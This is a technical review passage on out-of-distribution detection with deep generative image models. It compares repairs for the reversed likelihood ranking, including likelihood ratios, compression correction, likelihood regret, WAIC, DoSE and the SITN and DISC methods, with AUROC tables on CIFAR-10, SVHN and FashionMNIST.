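Most explanations of the reversed ranking have led to a detector designed to correct it. If images score highly because they are simple, for example, subtracting a measure of simplicity from their scores should correct the ranking. A working repair supports the explanation behind it, but only weakly if it was designed with the well-known failures in mind. The support is stronger if it also works on other datasets and doesn't worsen the ranking where likelihood already gets it right, as with a model trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

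### Subtracting the likelihood under a second model

Ren and colleagues, who found that black background pixels dominate the likelihood of clothing images, try to cancel the background's contribution. They train a second network on copies of the training images with randomly altered pixels, which should teach it the background statistics but little about the objects. The score is

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\text{background}}(x),$$

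and a low value marks an image as unfamiliar.

In the earlier example, a clothing model used 0.05 bits for each black pixel, 5 for each garment pixel and 8 for each pixel in a digit's strokes. Suppose the background model uses the same number of bits for black pixels and strokes but 6.5 for each garment pixel, because it was trained only on damaged garments. A garment covering 392 pixels then scores 588 bits, while a digit and an all-black image both score zero. The background cancels only if both networks predict it equally well, as Serrà and colleagues point out. A small garment would also score low, because the two models differ on few of its pixels.

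With PixelCNN++, the ratio raised the AUROC for digits against clothing from 0.091 to 0.997, and Ren and colleagues reported 0.912 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. Kamkari and colleagues applied it to a neural spline flow and obtained 0.666 for digits and 0.299 for SVHN. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, tried it with a VAE and obtained 0.961 and 0.298. The ratio therefore also succeeded on digits with the VAE, but neither of these two studies reproduced the SVHN result. This fits the proposed cause, since black backgrounds are common in FashionMNIST and rare in CIFAR-10.

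Schirrmeister and colleagues subtract the log-likelihood under a general image model instead, such as a Glow trained on 80 Million Tiny Images. They had found that Glow models trained on different photographs rank images almost identically, so the subtraction should remove what the models share and leave what is specific to the training set.

In the original Glow measurements, the CIFAR-10 model needed about 1,020 more bits to encode each image of a house number than a model trained on house numbers did. A general model would probably recover only part of that difference.

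This method needs outside images, which Bomatter and colleagues consider a drawback. It is also close to the density ratio that Zhang and Wischik recommend, with the general collection as the alternative distribution. Such a ratio can work whether the first model's high scores come from a bad fit or from a high true density, so the method's success would not favour either explanation.

### Subtracting the compressed size

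Serrà and colleagues use a general-purpose image compressor as the second model. A compressor that stores an image in $L(x)$ bits corresponds to a model that gives the image probability $2^{-L(x)}$. Their score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x)-L(x),$$

and a higher value means a less familiar image. If the trained model and the compressor are equally plausible beforehand, $S$ is the base-2 logarithm of the odds in favour of the compressor. One possible rule is therefore to reject any image with $S>0$, although their experiments only rank images by $S$.

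The table applies the correction to the FashionMNIST Glow scores. The compressed sizes are rough estimates for illustration. PNG can encode a long run of identical bytes with a few codes, so the all-black image should take about 16 bytes without the file header. The garment's size is based on an assumed rate of about 4.5 bits per pixel.

| Image | Negative log-likelihood | Compressed size | $S$ |
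|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 266 bits | 128 bits | 138 bits |
| Average garment | 2,319 bits | 3,500 bits | −1,181 bits |

By likelihood alone, the all-black image looks far more familiar than the garment. The correction reverses that order, and the zero threshold rejects the all-black image. The reversal holds whenever the garment's file is larger than 2,181 bits. The full PixelCNN that Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh trained on clothing used about 2,180 bits per garment, so a general compressor would have to match a specialized neural network to restore the old order.

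The sign of $S$ is less certain. The header and other fixed parts of a PNG add roughly 456 bits to every file, and counting them would change the black image's score to −318. Serrà and colleagues leave headers out of their measurements.

Whether an image passes the zero threshold also depends on how often the model generates it. The altered clothing model outputs a black image once in every hundred samples, so it needs only 6.6 bits for that image. $S$ is therefore about −121 and the rule accepts the image, although ranking by $S$ would still place it behind the average garment. A typicality test would reject the image in both models.

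The correction raised the AUROC for randomly coloured uniform images from 0.024 to 1.000 with Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Models trained on FashionMNIST also reached 1.000 on these images. For distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 with Glow and 0.929 with PixelCNN++. These results used FLIF, the most modern of the three compressors.

How well the repair worked depended on the compressor. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, even though all three compressed sizes were about equally correlated with that model's likelihoods. If the repair worked only by removing a general effect of complexity, three such similar measures of complexity should have worked about equally well.

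The choice of comparison images also affects some of the smaller gains. Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with the model's training images rather than with held-out images of the same kind. With Glow, the corrected score separated even CIFAR-10's test images from its training images, with an AUROC of 0.618. Part of the 0.736 AUROC for CIFAR-100 may therefore come from the images being new to the model rather than from their showing new categories.

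### Further training on one image

Xiao, Yan and Amit developed likelihood regret for VAEs. They train the model further on the single image under test and measure how much its likelihood improves:

$$R(x) = \log p_{\hat\theta(x)}(x)-\log p_\theta(x),$$

where $\hat\theta(x)$ stands for the parameters after the extra training. A familiar image should improve little, because the model already fits images like it. An unfamiliar image should improve more, even from a high starting likelihood.

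This method could have difficulty with an all-black image. The log-probability of a stored image cannot rise above zero, so the black image, which starts at 266 bits, can gain at most 266. An average garment starts at 2,319 bits and can gain much more. The method would flag the black image only if garments gained less than it did.

In the tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, regret raised the AUROC for digits against clothing from 0.235 to 0.967, and for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.249 to 0.855. But with a VAE trained on CIFAR-100, it reached only 0.349 on SVHN. CIFAR-100 closely resembles CIFAR-10, so the model's familiarity with house numbers does not easily explain the difference. For a VAE, regret can also measure something other than familiarity, because the extra training can improve the encoder's proposal and so raise the lower bound without changing the image's true likelihood under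 the decoder.

### Comparing the layers of a hierarchical VAE

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of latent variables, $z_1, \ldots, z_T$, with fine detail in the lower layers and broader structure in the upper ones. Havtorn and colleagues test whether the upper layers are enough to account for an image. They calculate the usual lower bound $\mathcal{L}(x)$, then a second bound $\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x)$ for which the encoder supplies only the layers above $k$. The model fills in the lower layers itself, from what it learned in training:

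$$\text{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x)-\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x).$$

For a familiar image, the model should fill in suitable detail, so the second bound should be only slightly worse. For a digit, a model trained on clothing might fill in garment details, which would make the second bound much worse.

The method worked well on the two well-known failures, with AUROCs of 0.984 for digits and 0.891 for house numbers in the same VAE comparison. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, it scored only 0.642, while plain likelihood scored 0.999. A later version that weights the layers adaptively scored 0.942 on house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model but 0.347 when the datasets were swapped. If the upper layers reliably revealed unfamiliar objects, they should have revealed animals and vehicles in a model trained only on house numbers.

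### Disagreement within an ensemble

WAIC, the score that Choi, Jang and Alemi borrowed from Bayesian statistics, assumes that separately trained models disagree about unfamiliar images. It subtracts the variance of their log-likelihoods from the average:

$$\text{WAIC}(x) = \operatorname{mean}_m\left[\log p_{\theta_m}(x)\right]-\operatorname{var}_m\left[\log p_{\theta_m}(x)\right].$$

Choi and colleagues reported that WAIC, computed with five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, reached AUROCs of 1.000 on SVHN and 0.997 on CelebA. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the SVHN result. In their paper on typicality, they also objected that there is no rigorous argument for why WAIC should measure how well an input fits a model.

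Bomatter and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.332 on SVHN using WAIC with five continuous flows. The variance across the flows was about the same for SVHN and CIFAR-10 images, so it could not correct the ranking. They suggest that their training method, flow matching, produces more consistent likelihoods than Glow does. WAIC also made detection worse in the opposite direction, lowering the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.980 to 0.745. With five VAEs, however, Li, Wang and colleagues obtained 0.943 on SVHN.

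Small differences between the models' scores are enough to change the outcome. In the original Glow measurements, house numbers outscored CIFAR-10 test images by 3,302 bits, or about 2,289 nats (units based on natural logarithms). If the log-likelihoods are in nats, an extra variance of 2,289 cancels this advantage on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of only 48 nats, or 0.022 BPD. An ensemble of five models could therefore rank house numbers below CIFAR-10 even if every model scored them about one BPD better and the exact figures differed only slightly.

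WAIC can thus succeed even if errors that differ between models are not the main cause of the high scores. Its success also depends on the units, because the variance has squared units and the mean does not. With log-likelihoods in BPD, the penalty for the same disagreement would be only about 0.0005.

### Unusual values of several statistics

Density-of-states estimation (DoSE), which Morningstar and colleagues proposed, measures several statistics $T_1, \ldots, T_K$ of each image. It estimates how each one is distributed across the training images, then adds the log-densities of the test image's values:

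$$\text{DoSE}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \hat q_k\left(T_k(x)\right).$$

A low DoSE total means that some of the statistics are unusually high or low. For flows, the statistics are the log-likelihood, the log-density of the noise and the volume term. An image could have an ordinary likelihood because an unusually high volume term cancels an unusually low noise density. A typicality test on the likelihood would accept it, while DoSE could still reject it.

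In the tests by Bomatter and colleagues, DoSE reached an AUROC of 0.802 on SVHN with a continuous flow trained on CIFAR-10, only slightly better than 0.790 for typicality. The 150 images it rated most unfamiliar were mostly CIFAR-10 images that it should have accepted, many with plain backgrounds. Their likelihoods are unusual for CIFAR-10. The AUROC doesn't show these errors because it averages over all pairs of images.

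### Training on known outliers

Outlier exposure, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, avoids the question of cause by giving the model examples of what to reject. It adds a second loss to the usual one:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}\left[\ell_{\text{in}}(x)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\ell_{\text{out}}(x)\right].$$

The second term penalizes the model for treating the outliers as familiar, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Serrà and colleagues list the published results for models trained on CIFAR-10. A generative model with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.758 on SVHN and 0.685 on CIFAR-100. A classifier with outlier exposure, which also had the category labels of its training images, had 0.984 and 0.933.

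These figures show that including suitable examples in training can change the ranking, as it did when Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath penalized a model trained on clothing images for giving digits high likelihoods. The figures don't explain why a model trained without such examples ranks house numbers so highly.

### Losses where likelihood already works

Researchers often test only the pairs on which likelihood fails. The table gives results for both directions between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The first AUROC in each cell is for a model trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the unfamiliar set, and the second is for the reverse. Kamkari and colleagues tested the neural spline flow, Bomatter and colleagues the continuous flow, and Li, Wang and colleagues the VAE.

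| Detector | Additional resource | Neural spline flow | Continuous flow | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | None | 0.063 / 0.987 | 0.105 / 0.980 | 0.249 / 0.999 |
| Background ratio | Model of altered images | 0.299 / 0.302 | – | 0.298 / 0.979 |
| Compression correction | Image compressor | 0.835 / 0.771 | 0.782 / 0.729 | 0.757 / 0.993 |
| Likelihood regret | Training on each test image | – | – | 0.855 / 0.948 |
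| Hierarchical VAE | None | – | – | 0.891 / 0.642 |
| WAIC | Five models | – | 0.332 / 0.745 | 0.943 / 0.969 |
| DoSE | None | – | 0.802 / 0.984 | – |

Kamkari and colleagues conclude that the background ratio and the compression correction "overfit" to the famous failures. With their flow, the compression correction raised the AUROC for digits against clothing from 0.073 to 0.939. For the SVHN model, however, it lowered the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.771 when CIFAR-10 photographs were the unfamiliar set, and from 0.996 to 0.639 when CelebA was. The background ratio lowered the CelebA score from 0.996 to 0.099.

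The formula for the compression correction suggests why. An SVHN model gives photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers, so plain likelihood detects them. Photographs also compress to larger files, so subtracting the file size removes part of the difference that made them detectable.

The size of these losses depends partly on a tuning choice. Kamkari and colleagues write both methods as

$$\xi(x) = \log p_\theta(x)+\lambda\,m(x),$$

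where $m(x)$ is the correction, and they report results for the best values of $\lambda$ they found. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives plain likelihood, so someone who chose $\lambda$ separately for each pair, with zero allowed, could never do worse than likelihood. The losses show that values of $\lambda$ that repair the famous failures do damage elsewhere. A user who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect can't choose between them.

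The pattern is less general when VAEs are included. On the SVHN VAE, the background ratio and the compression correction kept almost all of likelihood's success, with AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.993. The two flow studies agree closely on the compression correction, so the type of model appears to matter. Each of the three studies also ran the competing methods itself, and may have tuned its own method more carefully.

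The correction failed more severely with a continuous flow trained on CelebA's faces. Bomatter and colleagues found that it lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 0.728 to 0.224, and for SVHN from 0.179 to 0.077. SVHN's house numbers are simpler than the faces, so the correction should have helped there. With a VAE trained on CelebA, the correction raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 0.278 to 0.759.

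When Kamkari and colleagues replaced real clothing images with ones generated by their flow, the AUROC of the compression correction against digits fell from 0.939 to 0.044, while that of the background ratio rose from 0.666 to 1.000. The digits were equally simple in both tests, so the correction's performance must also depend on a difference between real and generated clothing, such as the low likelihoods that the flow gives to its own samples.

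### Testing the noise behind a single image

Signal in the Noise (SITN), a 2026 method from Bomatter and colleagues, runs a continuous flow backwards to find the noise for an image, then tests that noise instead of using the likelihood. If the image comes from the training distribution and the flow is perfect, its 3,072 noise values should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. That is enough values to run a statistical test on a single image.

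SITN combines two tests. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the distribution of the values with the Gaussian bell curve. The other statistic looks for correlations by dividing the noise into waves of different frequencies and comparing their power:

$$S_{\text{CV}} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the power}}{\text{average power}}.$$

For independent Gaussian values, this ratio should be close to 1. Repeated patterns concentrate the power in a few frequencies, which raises the ratio. SITN converts each of its two statistics into a percentile among held-out familiar images and takes the higher percentile.

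| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

SITN needs no outside images or pretrained networks, and it scored almost as well as likelihood on the pairs where likelihood works. Across 19 ways of corrupting CIFAR-10 images, it averaged an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.59 for likelihood. Images with Gaussian blur usually got higher likelihoods than the originals (AUROC 0.20), but SITN reached 0.75 on them. Its weakest result was 0.60, on images with altered contrast.

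Bomatter and colleagues reason that a flow preserves probability mass, so images from regions with little mass must correspond to unusual noise. Their results also fit a different explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues had already found that the noise from RealNVP keeps the outlines of digits because of how the network processes neighbouring pixels. Noise with visible outlines would fail the correlation test even if the outlines were not evidence of low mass.

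Familiar kinds of images can also produce unusual noise if they have plain backgrounds. Even for CIFAR-10 photographs, the flow left large flat areas visible in the noise, and SITN wrongly flagged some of these photographs. A perfect flow would not leave such areas visible, and Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture is the cause. So if SITN flagged an all-black image, the reason could be the network's trouble with flat areas.

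The method comes with a limit on false alarms, which the authors prove without assuming that the flow is accurate. With $n$ held-out images for calibration and a target rate of $\alpha$, the actual rate is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{4\sqrt{\log(4/\delta)}+\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 5,000 calibration images, a 5% target and $\delta=0.05$, this guarantees only that the rate is below about 20%. The rates measured on CIFAR-10 test images were much closer to the target. No similar guarantee covers missed unfamiliar images without assumptions about what those images are like.

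### Following an image through a diffusion model

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces DISC, a method that collects many measurements from a diffusion model instead of one score. DISC adds noise to an image at several levels, has the model remove it, and compares the noisy and cleaned versions. The comparisons cover pixel errors, local structure, texture and frequency. One of them, LPIPS, uses a separate pretrained network to measure how similar two pictures look. An isolation forest, an algorithm that finds points easy to separate from the rest, then learns which measurements are typical of familiar images.

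On CIFAR-10, DISC had an average AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.753 for pixel errors alone and 0.842 for the best classifier-based method. On ImageNet, DISC averaged 0.740 and the best classifier-based method 0.653. The unfamiliar sets for CIFAR-10 included flipped images, images with black patches, butterflies and handwritten digits, but not SVHN, so these averages can't be compared with the SVHN AUROCs above.

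DISC is mainly meant to identify the type of unfamiliar image it detects. On ImageNet, a small network trained on labelled examples identified the type correctly 62% of the time using DISC's measurements and 34% of the time using the combined scores of the classifier-based detectors. On CIFAR-10, both were correct about 71% of the time. Jaziri and colleagues extend a proof by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath to show that a single score can give identical results for several unfamiliar distributions. More measurements reduce this problem, but the same proof applies to any set of measurements that does not completely determine the image.

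Part of a detector's success can also come from how researchers prepare the images. Bomatter and colleagues cite experiments by Heng, Thiery and Soh with DiffPath, which measures how quickly and sharply an image's path through a diffusion model changes. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, its AUROC was 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the low-resolution images and 0.502 when they shrank the high-resolution ones. Enlarging made one dataset blurry, and the detector could use the blur to tell the datasets apart.

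### Working detectors with conflicting explanations

A detector needs very little information about CIFAR-10 to reject house numbers. In the measurements by Serrà and colleagues, a house number had a smaller PNG file than a CIFAR-10 image in about 92% of pairs. A detector that rejected small files would therefore have an AUROC of 0.923 without any generative model, and would beat several of the methods above. It would also reject every uniform image. With SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the test set, the same rule would rank about 92% of pairs wrongly. Any detector that penalizes simple images, whatever the reason, can do well when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, so this comparison is a poor way to choose between explanations.

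Some of the explanations behind working detectors cannot all be the main cause. The compression correction assumes that different models all give simple images high likelihoods, whereas WAIC assumes that the likelihoods of these images vary from model to model. Yet both methods detected house numbers when used with VAEs. Similarly, SITN relies on unfamiliar images having unusual noise, but DiffPath relies on diffusion models turning even unfamiliar images into roughly ordinary noise. Kamkari and colleagues, whose two-threshold detector reached 0.936 on house numbers, reject poor model fit as the cause. Kim and Yoon's added noise reached 0.992, mostly because of a separate image-recognition network.

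*Resultant* separates two possible causes within one VAE by using a different repair for each. One repair replaces the standard Gaussian prior with a distribution fitted to the latent variables of the training images, and the other adds a correction for complexity. The table gives the AUROCs for each repair alone and for both together.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | New prior | Complexity | Both |
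|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.235 | 0.897 | 0.341 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.249 | 0.396 | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The new prior produced most of the improvement in detecting digits, while the complexity correction produced most of the improvement for house numbers. So the two well-known failures may have different main causes, at least in this VAE.

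The complexity correction does not follow its own explanation exactly, however. Li, Wang and colleagues introduce it to cancel the advantage that low entropy gives to simple images. If $n$ is an image's measured complexity and $n_{\text{in}}$ is a reference value for the training set, the correction adds an amount proportional to

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} n/n_{\text{in}} & \text{if } n<n_{\text{in}},\\ 2-n/n_{\text{in}} & \text{if } n\ge n_{\text{in}}. \end{cases}$$

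An image half as complex as the reference and one that is 50% more complex both receive 0.5. The formula therefore penalizes any unusual level of complexity, which keeps the detector from losing accuracy on the SVHN model. Cancelling an advantage of simple images would require giving the more complex image a larger bonus. The detector's good results on all three pairs show that complexity helps distinguish these datasets, but not that low entropy caused the original ranking.
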